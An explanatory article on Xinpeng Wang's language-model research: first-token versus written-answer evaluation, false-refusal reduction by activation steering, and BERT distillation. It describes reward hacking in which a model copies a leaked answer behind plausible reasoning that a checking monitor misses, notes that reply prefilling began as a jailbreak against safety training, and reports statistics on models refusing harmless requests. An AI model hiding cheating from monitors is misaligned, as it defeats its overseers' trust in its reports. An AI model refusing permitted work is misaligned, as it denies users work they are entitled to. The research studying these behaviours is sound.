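# Xinpeng Wang's research on implicit reward hacking and first-token evaluation of language models

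## Who is Xinpeng Wang, and what does the research examine?

Xinpeng Wang is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and wrote a doctoral dissertation in Barbara Plank's group at LMU Munich. Most of Wang's papers since 2024 concern language models, the programs behind chatbots. They examine when people can trust what a model writes, or a quick measurement used instead of reading it. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the measurement may indicate option C while the model's written reply chooses B. Other papers deal with models that refuse harmless requests, and with models that get a high score by cheating while their written reasoning looks like ordinary problem solving.

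All of this work is co-authored. Wang's public record consists of research papers and contains no policy positions or forecasts of AI risk.

### Career and collaborators

Wang worked in computer vision before studying language models. Wang's personal homepage lists a master's degree in robotics, cognition and intelligence from the Technical University of Munich and a job as a student researcher in the university's Visual Computing & AI lab. Wang's research there was on indoor scene synthesis, the generation of furnished rooms by computer. It led to *SceneFormer*, a 2021 paper with Chandan Yeshwanth and Matthias Nießner about a model that generates a room from its floor layout and a text description. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies today's language models.

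Plank's lab, MaiNLP (short for Munich AI & NLP), lists Wang as a PhD student from 2022. The lab works on making language technology more robust and inclusive, with a particular interest in "human label variation", the fact that competent people often disagree about the right label for a text. Plank is a co-author of every paper on Wang's homepage after *SceneFormer*. Chengzhi Hu, who began as a student assistant in the lab, and Paul Röttger both worked on the two papers about reading a model's multiple-choice answers and on the paper about false refusals. In 2024, Wang and joint first author Bolei Ma published a review of attempts to measure the attitudes, opinions and values of language models.

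During the doctorate, Wang was a visiting researcher at New York University, advised by He He. Wang, Plank, He and two others wrote *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which proposes a way to detect cheating that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose it for an oral presentation in April 2026, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026) from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). Plank and Wang both belonged to MCML at the time.

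The publication list on MCML's *Research Group Barbara Plank* page dates Wang's LMU dissertation, *Evaluating and mitigating misalignment in language models*, to June 2026, so the homepage's description of Wang as a PhD student is out of date. Neither MCML nor the homepage lists a later position.

*On the Essence and Prospect*, a survey of alignment methods by Wang, Duan and colleagues, has a different Xinpeng Wang, at Tongji University in Shanghai, as its lead author. The LMU researcher's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Xinpeng Wang 0003*, lists the Tongji author as another person.

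### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these numbers logits. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and its probability is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

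Two features of this procedure matter for Wang's work. First, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply before it writes anything, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" after one round and take the most likely letter as the model's answer. This takes much less work than generating and reading a full reply, and Wang's first-token papers test whether it gives the same result. Second, each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model wrote earlier in the same reply.

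In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict tokens in a very large body of text. This alone does not make it a usable assistant. If asked for the capital of Peru, a model that has only been pre-trained may respond with another quiz question, because many web pages list quiz questions one after another. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that such a model may not follow instructions because nobody trained it to.

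Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and continue training the model on them. Training still raises the probability of each next token, but the text is now a reply to a request. The model also picks up habits, such as opening with a polite phrase or declining certain requests. Both habits come up in Wang's papers, because a reply that opens with "Sure" does not open with an option letter, and a model can learn to decline too many requests.

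### Rewards and written reasoning

Instruction tuning needs example replies to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score replies. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward, and training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[R(x, y)], with the reply y drawn from π given the prompt x,

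where R is the reward and E the average over many prompts and replies. The reward may come from a second model that people have trained on their own preferences between replies. *Foundations of Large Language Models* treats this use of human feedback as one of the two main approaches to alignment, with instruction tuning as the other. For mathematics and programming, developers can use a simpler scorer, a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs the submitted code against tests.

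Any such score is a proxy, which means it measures something close to what the designers want but not exactly that. Suppose the prompt for a math problem accidentally contains the solution, and the scorer checks only the final number. The model might calculate the answer in one reply and copy it from the prompt in another. Both replies get full marks, so training makes both more likely. If copying succeeds more often than calculating, training will tend to favor copying. Exploiting a flaw like this is called reward hacking.

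Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. This reasoning seems to show how the model reached its answer, which would make cheating easier to spot. It can also help the model, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68. Both numbers are then in its input, so it only has to add them.

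The mechanism allows the answer to depend on the written steps but does not guarantee it. The prompt stays in the model's input throughout, so the model can write a page of plausible algebra and then give a number copied from the prompt. A scorer that checks only the final number ignores the algebra. MCML compares the case to a student who already has the solution and works backwards to a neat derivation. A reader, or a second model that checks the reasoning for signs of cheating, would find nothing wrong with the page.

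### An early study: compressing BERT

Wang's first paper on language models predates these concerns and is about BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. It then serves as the basis for tasks such as classifying sentences, rather than writing replies. It was large for its day, so researchers tried to shrink it by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Their results conflicted, with two well-known methods, TinyBERT and MiniLM, each coming out ahead in its own developers' tests.

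*How to Distill your BERT* (Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2023) compares the main distillation methods under the same conditions. The methods differ in what the student model has to copy. In plain distillation, it copies the teacher's final output scores. Hidden-state transfer adds the vectors that represent the text inside the teacher's layers. Attention transfer adds the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token.

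The team tested these objectives in two settings. In the task-specific setting, the teacher had already learned a particular task, and a three-layer student learned that task from it. In the task-agnostic setting, a six-layer student imitated the teacher during general pre-training and learned individual tasks afterwards. The team evaluated the students on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark.

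Wang and colleagues conclude that attention transfer did best overall. In the task-agnostic setting, its better version averaged 81.3, against 79.3 for plain distillation. In the task-specific setting, the outcome depended heavily on the student's starting weights, which are copied from some of the teacher's layers. The table gives the average scores for three choices of layers, with layer 1 nearest the input and layer 12 nearest the output.

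| What the student copies | Start from layers 4, 8, 12 | Start from layers 1, 8, 12 | Start from layers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores only (plain distillation) | 71.8 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Hidden states of the whole text | 75.8 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention weights (KL divergence as the measure of distance) | 77.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Attention weights (mean squared error as the measure of distance) | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |

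Starting from the lower layers helped every objective, but it helped plain distillation by far the most. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the team reports an accuracy gain of up to 17.8 percentage points, from 68.1% to 85.9%. The paper's results table lists 66.5% and 86.2% for the same comparison, a gain of 19.7 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.

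The ranking of the objectives also depends on which layers the student starts from. Attention transfer beats plain distillation by about five points when the student starts from layers 4, 8 and 12, but loses by nearly two when it starts from layers 1, 2 and 3. A study that tried only the first set would have credited the objective with an advantage that came partly from the starting weights. These weights matter because task-specific training is short, which gives the student little time to move away from them. The choice of layers mattered much less in the longer task-agnostic training, except for one weak form of hidden-state transfer.

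"Best overall" therefore seems to mean "least sensitive to initialization". This fits the team's advice to use attention transfer in general, with plain distillation initialized from the lower layers as a simpler and faster alternative for a single task. The team leaves open why initializing from the lower layers works better.

In *ACTOR*, a second paper from 2023, Wang and Plank studied disagreement between the people who label hate speech. Their classifier had a separate output for each annotator, and the training procedure used the model's uncertainty to choose which posts to have labelled and by whom. When predicting the majority label, one version trained on about 30% of the annotations reached 94% of the score achieved with all of them. The experiment simulated annotation using existing labels, so it did not test what happens when live annotators lose interest or leave.

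## Does a model's first-token probability show what it will answer?

Multiple-choice tests are popular for evaluating language models because it is easy to compare one letter with an answer key. But the scorer first has to determine which letter the model chose. First-token evaluation is a shortcut that takes the most probable option letter at the start of the reply and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

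This procedure returns a letter regardless of what the model would have written. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.95, "C" 0.004 and "A" 0.002. First-token evaluation records C, but a written reply would almost certainly begin with "Sure" and might well go on to answer A. The procedure also records a letter when the model would have declined to answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, note that a letter can mislead even when it is the most probable first token, since the "A" in "A possible answer could be C" is an article.

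First-token evaluation made more sense for earlier models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, explain that a classifier built on BERT could output only the permitted options, and that models with only pre-training, such as GPT-3, followed instructions too poorly for their completions to be interpretable. Evaluators kept the method when instruction-tuned models arrived. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, including chat models, and used the probabilities of the option letters because mainstream evaluation frameworks did so at the time.

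### How often the letter and the reply disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the size of the problem on six instruction-tuned models. Three were versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were Mistral AI's models: two releases of Mistral 7b and the larger Mixtral 8x7b. The team asked each model 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, with the options in ten different orders. The options included "Refused", so first-token evaluation could register a refusal.

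The team also tried four wordings of the instruction. The loosest was to select one option. A stricter one added that the model should give only a single letter, and the strictest was to start the answer with a single letter. The fourth included a dummy question with the answer "C" to show the format.

To identify the answers given in the replies, one annotator labelled 2,070 replies and a second reviewed the labels. The team trained a Mistral model on part of this set to label further replies, and it labelled 99% of the test replies correctly. Searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop gave the correct label for 55%.

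Llama2-7b had a mismatch rate of 66.2% on OpinionQA. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama2-70b, and the Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama 2 models. Refusals were an important cause, since Llama2-7b refused up to 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable share of the mismatches involved no refusal. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but even an explicit instruction to start with a letter did not eliminate it. These figures come from replies generated by always choosing the most probable token. More random sampling reduced mismatches and refusals but made the answers less consistent.

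Researchers use survey questions like these to study the opinions that models express, a topic that Ma, Wang and others reviewed in 2024. A mismatch can be serious in such studies, because first-token evaluation may attribute an opinion to a model that declines to give one in its written answer.

The example template increased the mismatch between first-token and text answers in five of the six models. For Llama2-70b, the first-token answer was "C", the dummy answer in the template, about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest plain instruction. The text answers were spread more evenly, so the dummy answer had mostly affected the first-token probabilities. But when the team replaced "C" in the example with "A/B/C", both the first-token and text answers shifted towards A and B, which shows that text answers are also sensitive to the prompt.

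The team repeated the comparison on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to US history. Llama2-7b scored 41.0% by its text answers and 34.9% by first token, with a mismatch rate of 51.4%. The two methods can disagree even when their accuracy is similar. The older Mistral 7b scored 52.0% by text and 51.2% by first token, yet the methods gave different answers on 15.1% of the questions. The scores were close because the text answer alone was right about as often as the first token alone. This disagreement may not matter much for ranking models, but it does matter for predicting a model's answer to a particular question.

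### Are written answers more consistent?

Reading a model's reply would be a poor replacement for using its first-token probabilities if the reply changed with every trivial edit to the question. *Look at the Text* tests how stable replies are under such edits on MMLU with Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, Mistral 7b and Gemma 7b.

One of its measures is answer entropy, which shows how much the answer varies when the same question comes in several versions:

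H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. A model that chooses the same option in all ten runs has an entropy of 0. An 8-to-2 split has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The other measure, the standard deviation of recalls, comes from Zheng and colleagues. It captures selection bias, a tendency to choose certain option letters regardless of the answers they label. The recall for A is how often the model picks A when A is correct. If the correct answers are in random positions and the model has no preferred letter, the four recalls should be about equal. Recalls of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √((0.2² + 0² + 0² + 0.2²) / 4), or about 0.14. When Zheng and colleagues put every correct MMLU answer at position A, llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and it fell to 41.2% when they put every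 correct answer at D.

The table gives the main results from *Look at the Text*. The entropies are for reordering the options, which changed the answers more than typos or swapped words did.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
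| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

(The text accuracy of 43.1% for Llama2-7b differs from the 41.0% in *My Answer is C*, and neither paper explains why.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of text answers grows with the mismatch rate. The accuracies fit this well, but the entropies fit it only loosely, since Gemma has the highest mismatch rate but a slightly smaller entropy gap than either Llama 2 model. Mistral, whose replies usually open with the option letter, has no gap.

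Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") had a similar effect. It changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more often than it changed the text answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of the questions.

Llama 2 replies begin with a space token, and Gemma usually writes "Answer:" before the letter, so the first token may be the wrong position to read. The team also tried the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This helped slightly, but the text answers remained more robust.

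The team also compared text answers with PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' method for removing selection bias from first-token probabilities. PriDe assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter, observed) ∝ P(letter, prior) × P(content, debiased)

A letter's prior is the probability the model gives it regardless of which option it labels. PriDe estimates the prior by rotating the contents of the options through the letters on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions. On the remaining questions, it divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter, and the model gives A 0.40 and B 0.30 on some question. Dividing gives 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so the debiased answer is B.

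On Gemma and Llama2-7b, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, text answers were more accurate and showed less selection bias than PriDe's corrected answers. On Mistral, PriDe worked well and reduced the bias further. The comparison may slightly understate PriDe's performance, because the team applied it to each MMLU subject separately, which left fewer questions for estimating each prior. But more data would not fix PriDe's other limit, which is that it redistributes probability among the answer letters, and these don't show the model's answer when nearly all the probability is on "Sure".

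Both measures used to support the claim that text answers are more robust also favor a model that gives the same reply every time, even if that reply is a refusal. Llama2-7b refused all 895 MMLU questions on "moral scenarios", which the team attributes to its safety training. Its recall was therefore 0 for every letter, and the standard deviation of those recalls was also 0, which is a perfect score for selection bias even though the model answered no questions correctly. Consistency has to be read together with accuracy, and *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a metric that combines the two.

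Refusals cannot explain the Gemma result, however. Gemma rarely answered outside the given options, and its text answers were more consistent and 20.6 percentage points more accurate. But a large part of Llama2-7b's replies were refusals, so some of its stability may just be repeated refusal. Neither paper reports entropy for the answered questions alone.

There is also some evidence that selection bias can survive in written answers. When Zheng and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo reason step by step before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its recalls across answer options fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 percentage points. The 2024 results can fairly be read as showing that written answers are more robust than first-token evaluation for models that do not start with a letter, but calling written answers robust without that comparison would go too far.

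### The case for measuring probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) seems to recommend the opposite of Wang's papers. Hu and Levy wanted to know what models have learned about language. One way to test whether a model has learned English verb agreement is to give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Another is to quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to report its own predictions, so a model that has learned verb agreement may still answer wrongly.

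The direct measurement nearly always did best across word prediction, plausibility and grammar tasks. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor result from prompting does not prove that a model lacks particular linguistic knowledge, but they do not reject prompting in general. They tested no chat models, partly because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

Hu and Levy's disagreement with Wang is smaller than it looks. In the grammar comparison, their prompted method shows the model two numbered sentences, asks which is better, and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2". This is very close to first-token evaluation, and it did worse than their preferred method, which compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves without asking a question. Wang and colleagues make a related point in *My Answer is C*, that the trouble comes from asking a question in words and then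 reading a probability instead of the reply.

An evaluator could apply Hu and Levy's approach to multiple-choice tests by computing the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of this, but they acknowledge that they did not test it, and their data cover only the first token. Zheng and colleagues tried it on open models, with a correction for length. Selection bias fell in most cases, but accuracy usually fell too. It also remains unclear how much such scores depend on the question. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* addresses the worry that the options influence a model's decision more than the question does, and proposes a score that isolates the question's effect.

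### Starting the reply for the model

All the models in Wang's two papers date from 2023 and early 2024. Later work shows that the basic failure continued, but also offers an easy partial remedy. The evaluator writes the first few words of the reply, such as "The correct option is:", and reads the letter probabilities after them. The model continues from these words as if it had generated them, so the letter is the natural next token.

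Cappelletti and colleagues tested such answer stems on eight models and 14 benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter on only 9.5% of questions without a stem and on 99.3% with one. Stems worked less well for Microsoft's Phi-4, where that share rose from 10.7% to 41.2%. They also raised ordinary first-token accuracy on MMLU, from 63.1% to 68.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

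On three benchmarks, the team also compared answers given with the stem to free replies that another model had sorted into options. Accuracy was similar, and sometimes higher with the stem. But similar accuracy does not mean that the two methods give the same answer to each question, as the older Mistral model's results showed.

A stem also changes the behavior under study. The technique began as an attack on safety training, because a model whose reply already starts with "Sure! Here's the answer:" is less likely to refuse. Fewer refusals may be harmless or even useful on a science test, but on an opinion survey a stem could suppress the refusals that Wang's team found. A stem also keeps the model from reasoning first. Wang's later method for detecting reward hacking deliberately cuts reasoning short by forcing early answers.

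The newest evidence suggests that agreement between the most probable first letter and the written answer depends heavily on the prompt. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family ordinary multiple-choice questions about 240 passages, which the models knew only from short notes. The most probable letter matched the written answer in every case where the team could extract one. The study covered only small models and one dataset, but it shows that the mismatch rates from 2024 do not hold for every later model.

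The same models failed on more complicated prompts. Guo and colleagues quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an option letter, because the model started answering the quoted question. The scorer still produced a forecast because it used only the probabilities of the five permitted numbers.

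On the 240 passages, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the model would later get right from those it would get wrong. They averaged 0.493 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an answer stem raised the average to 0.615, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%, so the stem had corrected where the forecasts were measured without making the models good forecasters.

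Guo and colleagues propose a simple check: add up the probabilities of all the permitted answers. A total below one half means the model is more likely to write something else. In the "Sure" example above, the total would be below 0.05. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the score is worthless. In another of their tests, the models had to judge whether a proposed answer was true. Comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" still scored 0.660 at separating right from wrong MMLU answers, although the two words together had almost no probability.

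### How current evaluations read the answer

Some maintained software still uses first-token scoring, especially where one model grades another's work. Guo and colleagues found that 12 of the 44 grader configurations in AlpacaEval, a tool for comparing chatbots, read probabilities over a fixed set of answers. In OpenCompass, a large evaluation suite, 27 of 131 configurations for model graders quote a lettered question and then read the grader's first "A" or "B", which risks the confusion Guo and colleagues describe.

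Several recent papers score the written reply on multiple-choice benchmarks, as Wang recommended. This is almost necessary for models that reason before answering, because their first token begins the reasoning. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tells the model to finish with "the answer is (X)" and searches for that phrase. If the search fails, a second language model extracts the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) primarily uses a language model to extract answers, with text patterns as the fallback. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber go further and argue for formats in which models construct and explain their answers.

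Extracting an answer from a model's reply also introduces errors, which Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, treat as a source of inconsistent scores. The developers of the European model EuroLLM compared text patterns and a language-model judge with 1,200 human judgments and chose to rely on the judge (*EuroLLM-22B*, 2026). *ABCD* (2026) found that the main pattern for MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten options, worked on over 95% of replies from most models but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. When earlier patterns fail, the standard MMLU-Pro code takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the reply, so it can mistake the pronoun "I" for an answer.

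## Can false refusals be reduced while real refusals stay?

Llama2-7b's refusal to answer the MMLU questions on "moral scenarios" is an example of false refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, illustrate the problem with two questions, how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. A model should refuse the first, but it may also refuse the second because of the word "kill", even though killing a Python process only means stopping a program.

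How common false refusals are depends heavily on the test. In *FalseReject* (2025), eight models from 2024 refused an average of 6.2% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, but 40.65% of the prompts in the paper's own test. Size alone did not help much, since Llama-3.1-405B refused 42.46% of the prompts in the paper's test.

One remedy is to train the model further on such requests, which takes suitable data and computing time. Wang and colleagues instead change the model's internal computation while it runs, without further training.

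### Separating false refusals from genuine ones

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called activations. Prompts that the model treats alike tend to produce similar activations, so researchers can average the activations for each of two kinds of prompt and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a direction, and it describes how the activations shift between the two kinds of prompt.

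A toy model with only two numbers per list shows how this works. Suppose the average is (1, 1) for ordinary harmless prompts, (3, 1) for harmful prompts, and (2.6, 2.2) for harmless prompts that sound harmful. Subtracting the ordinary average gives (2, 0) for the harmful prompts and (1.6, 1.2) for those that only sound harmful. Scaled to length 1, these become

g = (1, 0), the genuine-refusal direction, and f = (0.8, 0.6), the false-refusal direction.

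The two directions overlap because a request that merely sounds harmful moves the activations partly the same way as a harmful one. Suppressing the false-refusal direction without removing this overlap also weakens genuine refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing one general refusal direction affected genuine refusals more than false ones.

The central step of Wang's method, orthogonalisation, removes the overlap:

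f′ = f − (f · g) g

The dot product f · g measures how far f points along g. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so the calculation subtracts 0.8 × (1, 0) from (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0, 0.6). The method suppresses only this cleaned direction, which is at a right angle to g.

Some requests are borderline, and developers may reasonably disagree about them. The paper's example is a question about cutting off a fish's head. For such cases Wang and colleagues propose partial orthogonalisation, which subtracts only a fraction λ of the overlap:

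f′ = f − λ (f · g) g

With λ = 1 the toy result is again (0, 0.6), and with λ = 0.5 it is (0.4, 0.6). A lower λ makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests. A developer can adjust how cautious the model is without retraining it, which is what "flexible" in the title refers to.

Orthogonalisation does not guarantee that genuine refusals survive, so this has to be checked in the model's replies. Both directions are estimated from a limited set of prompts, so g may miss part of what produces a genuine refusal, and orthogonalisation cannot protect that part. Later layers also combine the numbers in complicated ways, so two directions at a right angle in one layer may still affect the same behavior in later ones.

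### Results on Gemma and Llama models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five Gemma and Llama models, including Llama3-8B and Llama2-70B. They measured the compliance rate, the share of requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A good method should raise this rate on harmless requests and leave it low on harmful ones.

The method raised Llama2-7b-Chat's compliance rate on hard harmless prompts from 14.8% to 65.6%, though the model still refused about a third of them. Compliance on the harmful test set also rose, from 1.6% to 5.4%. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 47.6 to 47.2.

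The closest competitor was *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024), which Wang and colleagues call SCAN. Both methods find a refusal direction by subtracting average activations. SCANS estimates from the activations whether each request is harmful, then pushes the model towards refusing or answering. Wang's method instead applies the same change to every request and relies on orthogonalisation to preserve genuine refusals.

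In Wang's comparison on Llama2-7b, SCANS answered 91.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a widely used test of false refusal, against 85.2% for Wang's method. (Cao and colleagues' own table implies 90.8%.) But SCANS scored lower on MMLU, 40.5 against 47.2.

That makes Wang's method seem like the better trade-off, but the comparison depends heavily on the model. Llama2-7b had the largest MMLU loss of the four models for which Cao and colleagues report one, while Llama2-13b's score fell only from 53.6 to 53.0. The evidence that SCANS harms general ability is therefore strong for Llama2-7b but weak for Llama2-13b.

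How the two methods compare also depends on the test. On the hard prompts from OR-Bench, Cao and colleagues report that SCANS cut Llama2-7b's refusals from 91.1% to 60.2%, so the model answered about 40%, well below the 65.6% that Wang's method reached on hard harmless prompts. The two teams ran separate experiments with different starting values, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is the reverse of the gap on XSTest.

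SCANS also depends on its classifier. On XSTest, the classifier caught 95% of the unsafe prompts, but one in eight of the prompts it flagged was safe. Making the classifier slightly more lenient on Llama2-7b cut refusals of safe prompts from 9.2% to 3.6%, but refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 93.5% to 71.0%. Wang's method avoids this weakness because it doesn't need to classify requests as harmful or safe.

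### Does the model stay safe?

Wang and colleagues claim that their method reduces false refusals without making the model less safe. The share of harmful prompts that Llama2-7b answered rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, which is a small increase in absolute terms, and only some of the models show such an increase. But the harmful test set has just 128 prompts, so these percentages correspond to about two answered prompts before the intervention and seven after it.

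The data from this model alone can't establish a loss of safety or rule out a substantial one. The five extra prompts might be due to chance. Even if all five switched from refusal to compliance and none switched back, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. But the true rate could also be twice the measured one, since a standard 95% confidence interval for seven out of 128 is roughly 3% to 11%.

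Later experiments make it less likely that the earlier results were due to chance. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) used Wang's method as a baseline in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*. The table gives compliance rates before and after Wang's intervention, along with accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | Harmful prompts | MATH accuracy |
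|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.8% → 65.5% | 1.6% → 5.5% | 14.6% → 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 76.6% | 10.7% → 14.6% | 31.8% → 30.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5% → 95.8% | 61.5% → 62.9% | 38.8% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% → 77.6% | 28.3% → 30.1% | 54.8% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1% → 82.6% | 20.1% → 25.1% | 56.0% → 55.2% |

Compliance with harmful requests rose in all five models. It also rose in all five on a second set of harmful prompts, though only by one or two percentage points in each. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Wang's as carefully as their own, but an increase in every model is hard to dismiss.

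Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the model. Llama2-7b's compliance rose by about 51 points on harmless prompts and four points on harmful ones, which many developers might accept. Qwen3 14B improved by only 1.5 points on harmless prompts and worsened by five on harmful ones. It already answered most of the hard harmless prompts, so it had few false refusals left to remove.

The MATH results raise a separate doubt about general ability. Llama2-7b lost more than a third of its accuracy on MATH, although its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points in the same experiments. A four-option test like MMLU may be too coarse to detect damage that appears when a model has to write out a whole solution. The other four models lost between 0.6 and 1.6 points on MATH, so the large drop may be specific to Llama2-7b.

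All these rates also depend on how the researchers recognise a refusal. In their main results and the SCANS comparison, Wang and colleagues judged safety with WildGuard, a language model trained for safety moderation. Elsewhere they used string matching, which searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". String matching takes little compute but can misclassify replies. A reply that begins "I'm sorry your program has frozen" and then explains how to stop it would count as a refusal, while a vague reply that avoids the stock phrases would count as compliance.

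This may matter little for harmless requests. Cao and colleagues had three people judge replies from two models, and string matching came close to their verdicts. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, found that different judges agreed almost perfectly on rates of false refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance in borderline replies (0.356). A different judge would probably still find the large gain on harmless prompts, but could easily find that the small loss of safety is larger or smaller.

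The paper also gives two different XSTest compliance rates for the same model, 57.6% in one table and 42.4% in another, without explaining the difference. The appendix specifies where the team used WildGuard and where it used string matching, but this does not account for the gap. The two figures add up to 100%, so one could be a refusal rate mislabeled as a compliance rate. This is a guess, but it fits with Jiang and colleagues' table, which lists 42.4% as Llama2-7b's compliance rate on hard XSTest prompts after Wang's intervention.

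### Choosing the direction by first tokens

Subtracting averages at each of a model's many layers produces many candidate directions, and generating full replies to compare them all would be slow. Wang and colleagues instead rank the candidates with a first-token score, which measures the probability the model gives to typical refusal words at the start of its reply, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

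Relying on first-token scores is an odd choice for a team whose other papers that year showed that a model's first token may not match its full reply. An "I" that looks like the start of a refusal could also begin "I can help with that". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A misleading score does less harm here than on an opinion survey or an exam, because the team uses the score only to select the direction and then judges the intervention on full replies. A misleading score might lead the team to pick a mediocre direction, but it would not by itself inflate the reported compliance rates. A better selection procedure may even improve on the reported results. For models that reason before answering, however, the selection step would need a different measure.

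### Is one direction enough?

Jiang and colleagues object to using a single fixed direction for every request. They instead train a small separate network to distinguish activations that accompany appropriate behavior from those that accompany false refusals or harmful answers. As the model generates text, this network nudges the model's activations towards the appropriate kind, so the correction can vary by request. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised compliance with hard harmless prompts to 82.6%, compared with 76.6% for Wang's method. Compliance with harmful prompts fell slightly, from 10.7% to 9.4%.

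Other work on the geometry of refusal gives some support to the objection. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* suggests that no single direction may cover false refusals across different tasks, and reports better results from adapting the correction to the task. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals of harmful prompts and false refusals rose together along every refusal direction tested. Those directions were differences between averages, without Wang's orthogonalisation, so the result confirms that the overlap exists but does not test whether removing it works. Wang's later paper, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), turned to what refusals in different languages have in common.

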